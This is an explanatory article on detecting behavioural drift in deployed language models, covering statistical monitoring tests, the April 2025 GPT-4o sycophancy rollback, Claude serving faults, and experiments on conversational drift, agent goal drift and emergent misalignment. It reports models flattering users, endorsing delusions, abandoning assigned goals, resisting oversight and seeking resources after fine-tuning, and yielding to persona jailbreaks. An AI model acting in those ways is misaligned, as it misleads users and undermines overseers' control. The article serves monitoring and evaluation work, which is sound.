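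On a harder maths exam with only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points, the same model's accuracy in the 16-bit format had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 set-ups. When Yuan and colleagues used random sampling and averaged 64 attempts, the standard deviation across six set-ups fell to about 0.4 points. Averaging many attempts therefore removes most of this noise from an overall score.

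A reference copy on the evaluator's own machine doesn't share the service's chips, software or batches, so a sensitive enough test will detect differences caused by the serving system even if the weights are identical. Gao and colleagues' test isn't very sensitive to such differences. It had little power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model with 250 answers from each.

Other tests are much more sensitive. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts on which a model's two most probable first tokens are almost tied. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so the model starts giving the same token every time. Their method, B3IT, checks a model with only three one-token answers to each of five prompts. It can often detect a single step of fine-tuning, but the researchers note that changes in chips or software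 can also affect the outputs.

Over 23 days, B3IT detected lasting changes in eight of 53 commercial services. One matched an entry in Together's public change log saying that the company had redirected customers from one Mistral model to another twice its size. Without that entry, the evaluator would have known only that something had changed.

One partial remedy is to run the reference copy in several plausible ways and flag the service only if it differs from all of them. Gao and colleagues did this with two levels of precision, and acknowledge that it may make the test less powerful. An evaluator could add other chips and serving programs, so that the test flags fewer harmless differences, but it would probably also miss more real ones. *Ventor-QTest* cautions that questioning a service from outside can't establish whether a deviation is harmless engineering or a breach of what the company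 advertised.

### Betting on a change in one behaviour

Evaluators often care more about one behaviour than about whether the answers are identical. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to both the original model and the current one. A scoring program then rates each answer from 0 to 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity (rude or hateful language).

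They designed the test for repeated use, which causes trouble for ordinary tests. An evaluator who runs an independent test every day, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm within 20 days. Richter and colleagues avoid this by treating the evidence as a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on how the next pair of scores will differ. After each prompt, the winnings W change as follows:

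new W = old W × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Here b is the original model's score and b′ is the current model's. The function φ is a small neural network that sets the bet. It learns only from earlier prompts, and its output lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The tolerance ε is zero if the evaluator wants to detect any change.

Suppose φ is 0.2 for a clean answer and −0.2 for a toxic one, and ε is zero. If the original model's answer is clean and the current model's is toxic, the winnings are multiplied by 1.4. In the opposite case they are multiplied by 0.6, and if the answers are both clean or both toxic, they stay the same. When the model hasn't changed, the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely, so the average factor is 1 and the gambler can't expect to gain.

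The test raises an alarm when the winnings reach 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of a false alarm. At 5% the threshold is 20. Nine disagreements in a row with the current model on the toxic side would exceed it (1.4⁹ is about 20.7). Ville's inequality guarantees that, without a real change, the chance of reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the test runs. The evaluator can therefore check after every prompt and stop at any time.

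To allow a tolerance of ε, the test divides the gambler's payoff from each bet by e^ε. Richter and colleagues measure the distance between two models as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If that distance is no more than ε, each bet multiplies the gambler's money on average by at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. A change within the tolerance therefore gives the gambler no expected profit.

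To see whether the test works, the researchers fine-tuned three small open models to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each along the way. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts to detect more distant versions. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, the test raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

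They also fine-tuned five versions of Llama 3, each on a different group of ordinary tasks, and average toxicity rose. The most toxic version was trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, and it was more toxic than a version that someone had deliberately made less likely to refuse. With a tolerance of 0.0038, the test detected all five versions every time. It detected them less often as the tolerance approached each version's actual distance from the original.

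The figure of 0.0038 is the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. An evaluator could likewise set a tolerance by measuring the distance between two serving systems that run identical weights, so that the test wouldn't flag differences of that size. The test would still miss changes that the scoring program doesn't measure. Richter and colleagues add that it isn't designed to find backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a rare trigger.

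### Monitoring a service every few hours

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that compares a commercial service's answers with its earlier ones, so it doesn't need a reference copy. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts, and the replies, each a few tokens long, form a "fingerprint".

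Software turns each reply into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map where similar replies lie close together. Stability Monitor then calculates the energy distance between the new fingerprint and the baseline. For each prompt, this is

One way to test a served model against a reference copy of its weights is to take twice the average distance between a new reply and a baseline reply, then subtract both the average distance between two new replies and the average distance between two baseline replies.

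This is much like the MMD, but uses distances instead of similarities. Stability Monitor sums the results over all prompts and gets a p-value from a permutation test. It then combines the p-values from successive fingerprints into a running measure of evidence, and records a change when that measure passes a threshold.

Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they hosted themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour and making one change at a time:

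| Change | Fingerprints until detection |
|---|---|
| Different model family (Qwen to Llama) | 1 |
| Newer version of the same model | 1 |
| 16-bit weights to 8-bit weights | 1 |
| Different serving program | 1 |
| Temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

The small temperature change took 18 hours and 14,400 requests to detect, because no single fingerprint was convincing and evidence had to accumulate over many. At one fingerprint every four hours, detection would have taken three days. The test can also detect changes in the serving system. When Leshin and colleagues changed only the serving program, the alarm came at the next fingerprint.

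The same thing seems to have happened in a commercial service. In December 2025, Stability Monitor recorded a change in the answers of a model hosted by Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched to another hardware provider. The alarm was correct, but the change probably came from the switch in hardware rather than from new weights.

Some services vary so much that a single alarm is weak evidence of an update. In November 2025, almost every fingerprint of the model Kimi K2 on DeepInfra set off an alarm, while the service run by Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no changes. Leshin and colleagues suggest that companies may send requests to a mixture of machines, which would make the answers vary even without an update.

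They also compare each company's fingerprints with the pooled fingerprints of all other companies offering the same model over the same period. The other companies serve as a rough control for detecting changes that affect only one company.

### What resetting the baseline hides

After each alarm, Stability Monitor makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline. If it kept the old one, a single lasting change would keep setting off alarms and could hide the next change. But after a reset, comparisons measure only changes since the last alarm.

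The number of alarms doesn't measure how far a model has moved since monitoring began. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests at first, and three updates reduce this to 96%, 93% and 90%. If each update sets off an alarm, the log will show three changes. Each comparison will show a drop of 3 percentage points, and none will show the total drop of 9. If one update instead lowers the rate to 90% and another restores it to 99%, the log will show two changes, although the rate is back where it started.

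Slow drift is less of a problem for Stability Monitor, because its baseline stays the same until an alarm. It would be more serious for an evaluator who allows some change and adopts each approved update as the new baseline. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 on Richter and colleagues' scale, and ten updates each move the model by 0.008 in the same direction. Every update would pass, but the total distance would be 0.08. For comparison, the distance between Llama 3 and the version modified to refuse less often was 0.076.

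Richter and colleagues' test avoids this when the evaluator keeps comparing the current model with the original, which requires a frozen copy of the original. In the same example, the distance would reach 0.016 after the second update, already beyond the tolerance.

Stability Monitor could add a similar check without a copy of the model. It stores every fingerprint and always uses the same prompts, so its operators could compare the newest fingerprint with the first as well as with the current baseline. This would be harder with B3IT, whose prompts depend on near-ties in one version of the model. Once a change has broken a prompt's near-tie, that prompt may no longer reveal further small changes, and the evaluator may have to find new prompts.

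## Three changes in deployed services: an update, a serving fault and a long conversation

A monitoring alarm shows that a service's answers have changed, but seldom why. The provider may have changed the weights or the serving system, or the model may be responding to a long conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic have explained several changes to their own services, and researchers have deliberately produced drift within conversations. Because the causes are known in these cases, it is possible to work out what a frozen copy would have shown in each.

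### An update: GPT-4o in April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt to soften the behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

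The fault was in the model's weights. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier account from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the mistake to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

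OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version |
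| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process | No result |

An A/B test gives some users the new version while others keep the old one. This is close to a comparison with a frozen copy, because the old version is still running and both versions face the same week's news and the same kinds of user. OpenAI therefore had a suitable control, but it measured the wrong outcome.

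The measure was worse than merely incomplete, because sycophancy can raise it. Suppose that the share of answers users approve of depends on how useful the answers are and how much they flatter. The change in approval between the old version and the new one is then

change due to usefulness + change due to flattery.

A rise of 2 percentage points in approval could come entirely from the new version being more useful, or it could combine a 1-point loss from being less useful with a 3-point gain from flattery. A larger test would measure the rise more precisely but would not distinguish these cases. The ratings were also part of the training signal, so a model that had learned to win approval at the expense of honesty would have done well in the test for the same reason it did well in training.

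The testers came closer to noticing the problem. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some were concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave the good figures more weight than a few testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". The company doesn't report how often its testers feel that a version is slightly off when nothing is wrong with it, so it's hard to say how much their unease should have counted at the time.

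Questions that test for sycophancy would probably have revealed the difference between the two versions. An evaluator could give both versions the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. A sycophantic model would praise the plan more when it was presented as the user's. If this gap in praise was larger in the new version than in the old one, the update had made the model more sycophantic.

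Evaluators have to think of a trait before they can write such a test. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work hadn't become part of the release process. Gao and colleagues' equality test needs no list of traits, but it would flag good and bad updates alike, because an update is supposed to change the answers. It might be more useful to show people pairs of answers from the old and new versions and ask them to describe any pattern in the differences.

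OpenAI had also tested the parts of the update separately, and each had looked beneficial. Such tests can't reveal a problem that appears only when the parts work together. The company then evaluated the combined model, but not for sycophancy. It has since said it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block a release over behavioural problems, even when an A/B test looks good.

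### A serving fault: Claude in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to faults in the serving system, which overlapped in time:

| Fault | Claude models | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; main fix on 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
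| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August; 25 August–2 September | Not published |
| Errors in choosing the next token | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August; withdrawn for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September | Not published |

In the routing fault, some ordinary requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a new context window of a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent many more ordinary requests to these servers. Once a conversation had reached one of them, its later messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

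A wrong setting on some of Anthropic's servers caused the corruption by occasionally giving a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai or Chinese word in the middle of the answer, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The errors in choosing tokens had a longer history. Claude runs across many chips, which together work out which next tokens are most probable. In December 2024, Anthropic found that the most probable token was sometimes left out because different steps of the calculation used different numerical precision. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they rewrote the code and believed they had fixed the original cause. The workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes gave completely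 wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Before releasing changes, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers check the results by hand, and tries the changes on a small group. These checks missed the decline that users reported. Anthropic says this was mainly because its evaluations were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still succeed.

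The small share of affected requests would have made a noisy evaluation even less useful. Suppose that a model normally solves 80% of test questions and that a misrouted request has only a 60% chance of success. If 0.8% of requests go astray, the average score falls by

0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points.

If an evaluator asks the service and a healthy copy n questions each, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n). A fall of 0.16 percentage points reaches two standard errors when n is about 500,000. When 16% of requests are misrouted, the fall is 3.2 percentage points and about 1,250 questions each are enough. A comparison could therefore have caught the routing fault easily at its peak, but hardly at all in its first three weeks.

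Even 1,250 questions might not be enough to detect the fault if the evaluator sends them all in one session. Later messages in a session tended to go to the same servers as earlier ones, so one session could miss the fault while another could show it in every answer. The number of separate sessions therefore matters more than the number of questions. This routing also helps explain why users contradicted each other, since some had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

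Each fault also had its own symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change in traffic.

### Where the frozen copy has to run

A frozen copy could have helped, but only if it ran in the right place. In the invented figures below, a serving fault lowers the score from 80% to 70% and the weights haven't changed.

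| | Healthy serving system | Faulty serving system |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 80% | 70% |
| Current weights | 80% | 70% |

If the evaluator runs the frozen copy behind the same faulty system, the copy and the deployed model both score 70%, and the comparison doesn't show the decline that users are complaining about. If the copy runs on a healthy system elsewhere, it scores 80% against the service's 70%, which reveals the decline. New weights could also cause that gap, so the evaluator has to run the current weights on the healthy system too. They score 80% there, which shows that the serving system caused the decline.

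This resembles the crossover of beta-blockers in a one-eye drug trial, where the drug also reaches the untreated eye. The parallel is an inference, and it is limited because an evaluator with the weights can run the copy on different machines, while a doctor can't move the untreated eye to another body.

Running the frozen copy on the same faulty system is harder than the table suggests. The routing fault affected requests for Sonnet 4, so a copy under another name might have escaped it. The errors in choosing tokens depended on batch size. A copy that received only an evaluator's few questions would have run in smaller batches than the public service, and might have worked perfectly on identical machines. Anthropic found that these errors also depended on whether engineers had debugging tools on, and that the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

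The Chinese developer Zhipu AI seems to have had similar trouble. Users of its GLM-5 models complained of garbled and repeated output in complex programming tasks, and *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* links these problems to high load. To find such faults, an evaluator needs to send questions through the live service at busy times and compare the answers with those of a copy known to work.

In August 2025, outsiders could make a rough version of this comparison because Amazon and Google also offered Claude on their own platforms. The corrupted output didn't affect those platforms, so someone who sent the same English questions to Anthropic and Amazon might have noticed foreign characters only in Anthropic's answers. Amazon's platform was a less reliable control for the routing fault, because that fault also affected up to 0.18% of Amazon's Sonnet 4 requests.

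Anthropic has since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions of the serving software from broken ones. It also said it would continuously run quality evaluations on the systems customers use.

### Later reports from coding assistants

OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, drew similar complaints in the autumn of 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week-long investigation that found no single large cause. In several checks, the team held most of the service fixed and varied one part. It ran the same evaluations on each type of hardware, found slightly worse results on some older machines, and removed those machines. It also tested successive versions of the Codex software and two months of changes to the prompts, and found that neither had made the assistant worse.

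A provider can also keep frozen copies of its serving software. If these old versions still run, it can test the serving system's past state, just as saved weights let it test the model's. The Codex team compared the exact tokens that versions of one component spanning several months had sent to the model. It found two extra line breaks and concluded that they made no difference.

The team found a fault that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. It also looked at compaction, which Codex uses when a conversation has almost filled the context window. The model summarises the conversation, and a new context begins with that summary. Evaluations confirmed that results get worse as compactions accumulate within a session, and a growing share of sessions used compaction.

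Users could therefore have had worse results on average even if neither the weights nor the software had got worse. A frozen copy of the whole service would have shown no decline on fresh questions, but it would have done about as badly as the current service if given the same long sessions that users have today.

The closest counterpart from 2026 is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Besides the faulty system prompt and the deleted reasoning, it describes a deliberate change on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to shorten waiting times. Anthropic reversed this on 7 April after complaints. All of these changes were in the products built around the model and didn't affect the API, so someone who monitored Claude through the API would have found nothing wrong.

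The system prompt instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests. It told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and, for most tasks, no more than 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This test compared the same weights with and without a line of text, so any difference beyond chance had to come from that line. As with GPT-4o, the control was easy to obtain, but finding a measure that responded to the change was difficult.

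Such explanations don't always satisfy users. Fortune (2026) reports that some had cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses. Other companies have explained less. According to *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026), the head of Codex said in May 2026 his team had fixed two faults that might explain about 48 hours of poor results from GPT-5.5, but OpenAI published no formal report. Outsiders couldn't tell which part of the service had gone wrong.

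The fault that deleted reasoning in Claude Code was hard to find for another reason. It affected only sessions idle for more than an hour. A standard evaluation starts each question in an empty session, so it would have missed the fault however many questions it included.

### A long conversation and a fresh instance

A model's behaviour can also change during a conversation even if the weights and serving system stay the same, because each reply depends on everything in the context, including the model's own earlier replies. If an evaluator gave a frozen copy the same conversation, the copy would tend to change in the same way, and the comparison would not reveal the change. The control has to be a fresh instance with the same weights, system prompt and serving system, but without the earlier conversation.

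Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how far models move away from the helpful assistant that their developers trained them to be. They used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. While a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the average activations when each model behaved normally and when it played any of 275 characters, such as a bard, a ghost or a consultant. They then defined the Assistant Axis as

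average activations as the assistant − average activations across the roles.

A reply's position along this axis shows how closely the model's internal state resembles its usual one as an assistant. To track changes in that position, the researchers had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The three models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing. They moved much further away in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. This pattern held for each model with each of the three simulated users.

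The user's messages change over a long conversation, so a change in the assistant's replies doesn't show that the conversation's length caused it. By the tenth turn, a distressed user may be saying things that would draw an unusual reply even at the start of a conversation. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position.

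The earlier conversation may still have a significant effect. People write their messages in response to what the model has said, so the latest message partly reflects the conversation before it. To separate the two influences, an evaluator has to keep the message the same and change only the history.

### Replaying the same next message

Suppose that a conversation has reached its fortieth message. The evaluator saves the history and sends that message to two instances, one with the history loaded and one without. Let B(h, x) be the average score for some behaviour when the model answers message x after history h, and let B(0, x) be the score when a fresh instance answers it. The effect of the context is

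B(h, x) − B(0, x).

The two sides differ only in their history. The invented figures below show the share of replies that endorse a user's false belief.

| | First message | Fortieth message |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh instance | 2% | 20% |
| Instance with the full history | – | 35% |

Comparing the start of the conversation with the end shows a rise of 33 percentage points, from 2% to 35%. The fresh instance shows that 18 of those points come from the fortieth message being more provocative than the first, and the other 15 come from the conversation history.

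An evaluator can load the same history many times and sample a new reply each time without changing the original conversation. For a null test, the evaluator can load it on both sides of the comparison.

The message has to make sense on its own, so a request that the model should refuse is a better choice than "Do the same for the other one". If the fortieth message depends on earlier ones like that, a fresh instance can only reply with a request for clarification, and the gap won't measure drift. Some effects of context are desirable. A model that has been told about a user's nut allergy ought to recommend different recipes. A gap shows that the history affects the answers, but the evaluator still has to judge whether it has made them worse.

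In part of their work, Lu and colleagues used this design with a history of only one turn, in which the model played one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question. They combined the roles with ten questions to make 2,750 openings and followed each with the same 440 harmful requests. The further an opening had moved the model from the assistant end, the more often it gave harmful answers, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

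Position on the axis therefore accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Much of the rest depended on the character. For example, a demon and an angel are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. An evaluator who watched only this internal measure would miss such differences, so the measure can't replace comparing the answers.

The same paper indicates how large the effect of context can be. When a system prompt told the models to play a character likely to cooperate with harmful requests, they gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the requests alone, as a fresh instance would. These prompts were deliberate attacks, so the gap is better evidence of what context can do than of what happens in ordinary conversations.

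The change can also reverse within a conversation. In one example, Qwen began by playing an information broker who helped with insider trading. After the user asked for enough ordinary explanations, the model's activations returned to the assistant's usual range. It had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests, but it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

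### Replaying a whole conversation

Lu and colleagues also replayed complete conversations to test a way of preventing the drift. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the axis. If the model's activations fall below the minimum τ, the software moves them back up to it:

new h = h − v × min(p − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction of the axis and p is the current position along it. If τ is 5 and p is 3, the formula adds 2 units toward the assistant. If p is 8, nothing changes.

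The researchers sent the same user messages to each model with and without the cap. In one conversation, Qwen told a user with growing delusions, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The capped version was more cautious and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another conversation, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised the signs of serious distress. Across a larger set of harmful prompts, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

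Replaying a whole conversation gives a less exact comparison than replaying one message. Once the capped model gives a different reply, the user's next message responds to something the capped model didn't write, and the two histories differ more with every turn. Lu and colleagues found that this didn't seriously disrupt the conversations. But a real user might have calmed down after the better replies, and a replay with fixed user messages can't show that.

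The experiments are also limited because language models simulated most of the users, and none of the tested models was among the most advanced or had reasoning switched on.

### Agents that lose sight of their goal

Long histories matter even more for agents, which can work for hours on one task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage an imaginary investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The agent then received news stories and emails over several simulated quarters that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but did not directly tell it to change its goal.

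The control was an agent with the same goal, no investments, and nothing in its context except the system prompt. If φ is the share of the available money that an agent puts into stocks that fit its goal, the drift score is

φ of the control − φ of the tested agent,

or zero if the result is negative. If the control invests 80% of its money in suitable stocks and the tested agent 60%, the score is 0.2. The researchers ran each comparison with 20 random seeds and averaged the scores.

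Setting negative results to zero before averaging creates a small upward bias, because chance differences then count only when they are positive. If nothing has drifted and the differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score will be about 0.04. A null test between two sets of control runs would reveal this bias. It can't explain the main results, which are much larger. When the goal was stated briefly, agents told to maximise profit had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions had scores of 0.25 to 0.37. Explicitly telling agents to pursue only their assigned goal greatly reduced the drift.

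In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit as a step towards its real goal of low emissions, then switch to that goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 quarters of profit-seeking, which filled more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Agents were generally worse at selling old, unsuitable investments than at choosing new ones.

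Arike and colleagues then replaced parts of the history to find out what caused the drift. When they swapped the profit-seeking phase for one long message repeating a single token, most agents drifted much less, so length alone was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies. They take this as a sign that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. An agent that copies random text also can't use its trading tools, so the high drift scores may partly measure confusion.

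### Inheriting another agent's history

Newer models drift less under this kind of pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025 and found almost no drift over 30 quarters. Only the older GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted as before. In a second test, the newer models were given the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and continued it for ten more quarters.

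| Model | Starting fresh, under pressure | After taking over the drifted run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Almost no drift | Consistently returned to the goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Almost no drift | Usually identified the goal but struggled to pursue it |
| Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Almost no drift | Adopted the drift and generally added to it |

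All of these models would have looked about equally reliable in a test that starts from an empty context, because the differences appeared only after the researchers supplied a bad history. A short test of whether each model obeys the system prompt over a conflicting user message didn't predict the results well either. Qwen3-235B did fairly well on that test but inherited the drift, while the Gemini models did badly on it but often held to their goals elsewhere.

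A model's own history can have the same effect. In another experiment, after each model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

Menon and colleagues used a single drifted run for the takeover under pressure, so another history might have produced a different ranking. Drift also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency department, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure.

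The investment results also don't separate the effects of the conversation and the portfolio, both of which the new agent inherits. The study's drift score depends on what the fund holds, so a model that takes over a badly invested fund starts with a high score before it makes any decisions. In some experiments, models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. A matched fresh instance would receive the same portfolio, system prompt and quarterly update, but not the earlier messages. If it sold the unsuitable stocks and the instance with the earlier messages kept them, the difference would come from the conversation.

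Opening a new chat with a commercial chatbot doesn't always produce a fresh instance. ChatGPT can remember things about a user between conversations, and OpenAI found that this memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a general effect. If the control has access to the same memories as the long conversation, part of the effect the evaluator wants to measure will also appear in the control, and subtraction will understate it. The evaluator needs to switch the memory off or use an account that has none.

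## Drift induced on purpose: choosing the right control for a fine-tuned model

An evaluator who finds no difference between a deployed model and its frozen copy still needs to know how large a difference the test could have missed. One way to find out is to change a model by known amounts and see how large the change must be before the comparison shows it. Kaplan did this with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, which always answers directly, and Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason first.

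The experiment relies on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on only insecure code. The model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for humanity's eradication.

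Kaplan fine-tuned the two models on 6,000 medical questions with answers. Some answers were correct and the rest subtly harmful, and the harmful share ranged from 0 to 100%. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so only the content of the answers varied. Three sets of questions then tested the models on other subjects:

- Self-interest: does the model turn down resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't need? (30 questions in six wordings each)
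- Oversight: does it accept being stopped or modified? (30 questions in six wordings each)
- Harmful requests: does it refuse them? (35 questions in one wording each)

A larger Llama model judged whether each reply was aligned, counting hedged replies as not aligned. Drift is the fine-tuned model's share of aligned replies minus the control's, in percentage points.

Kaplan scored the sets separately because a combined score had obscured a large change in a trial run. Across seven kinds of behaviour, the model trained on harmful advice scored only 2.6 points lower overall, which was within the noise, but its self-interest score fell by about 18 points. The largest change in a trial run tends to be an overestimate, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiments, and on those the self-interest score fell by 12 points.

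### Two controls for two questions

Kaplan compared each harmful fine-tune with the unmodified model, which serves as a frozen copy, and with a matched benign fine-tune trained only on the correct answers. The table shows Qwen's share of aligned replies.

| Test | Unmodified | Trained on correct advice | Trained on harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, reasoning on | 87.1% | 78.6% | 62.3% |
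| Self-interest, reasoning on | 95.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% |
| Self-interest, reasoning off | 82.8% | 87.8% | 44.8% |

The difference from the frozen copy has two parts:

harmful − unmodified = (benign − unmodified) + (harmful − benign).

In the top row, refusals fell by 24.8 points, of which 8.5 came with the harmless training and 16.3 with the harmful content. An evaluator who had only the frozen copy would have blamed the harmful content for the whole drop. In the bottom row, the same evaluator would have underestimated the effect. Self-interest fell by 38 points from the frozen copy but by 43 from the benign fine-tune, because the benign fine-tune, trained on correct advice, scored slightly better than the frozen copy.

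Comparing a fine-tuned model with its frozen copy shows whether its behavior has changed, and comparing it with a matched benign fine-tune shows whether the harmful content caused the change. The choice of control matters most when harmless training does damage. After training on correct medical advice alone, Llama refused harmful requests 19 percentage points less often than the unmodified model, and Qwen with reasoning off refused them 31 points less often. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on sound advice could therefore make it less safe. Only a comparison with the frozen copy would reveal this, because a second benign fine-tune would have lost the same refusals.

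Those two figures are imprecise. They come from 35 questions, with standard errors of about 7 points for Llama and 8 for Qwen, and Kaplan did not plan the comparisons in advance. But earlier research also found that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals.

### A benchmark with 104 matched controls

Domingues and colleagues used the same kind of control on a larger scale. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and trained a benign counterpart for each of the 104 combinations. For 12 of the datasets, the counterpart had the same prompts with harmless answers. They then measured eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. If r is the share of misaligned replies before fine-tuning and r′ the share afterwards, the shift is

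(r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every reply has become misaligned. If the share of misaligned replies rises from 20% to 40%, the shift is 0.25.

The mean shift was 0.233 for the harmful fine-tunes and −0.023 for the benign ones. On average, harmless training barely moved the models, and the harmful answers account for almost all of the effect. The pattern was less clear for individual behaviours. On deception, the shift was 0.429 after harmful training and −0.114 after benign training, so comparing the harmful fine-tunes with the unmodified model understates the effect of the harmful answers by about a fifth.

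Unlike Kaplan's benign fine-tunes, the ones in this benchmark didn't become more willing to provide dangerous content. This may be because Domingues and colleagues trained more gently, with a single pass through the data and a quarter of Kaplan's learning rate. The two studies also used different tests. Since their results differ, an evaluator can't assume that harmless training will leave refusals intact.

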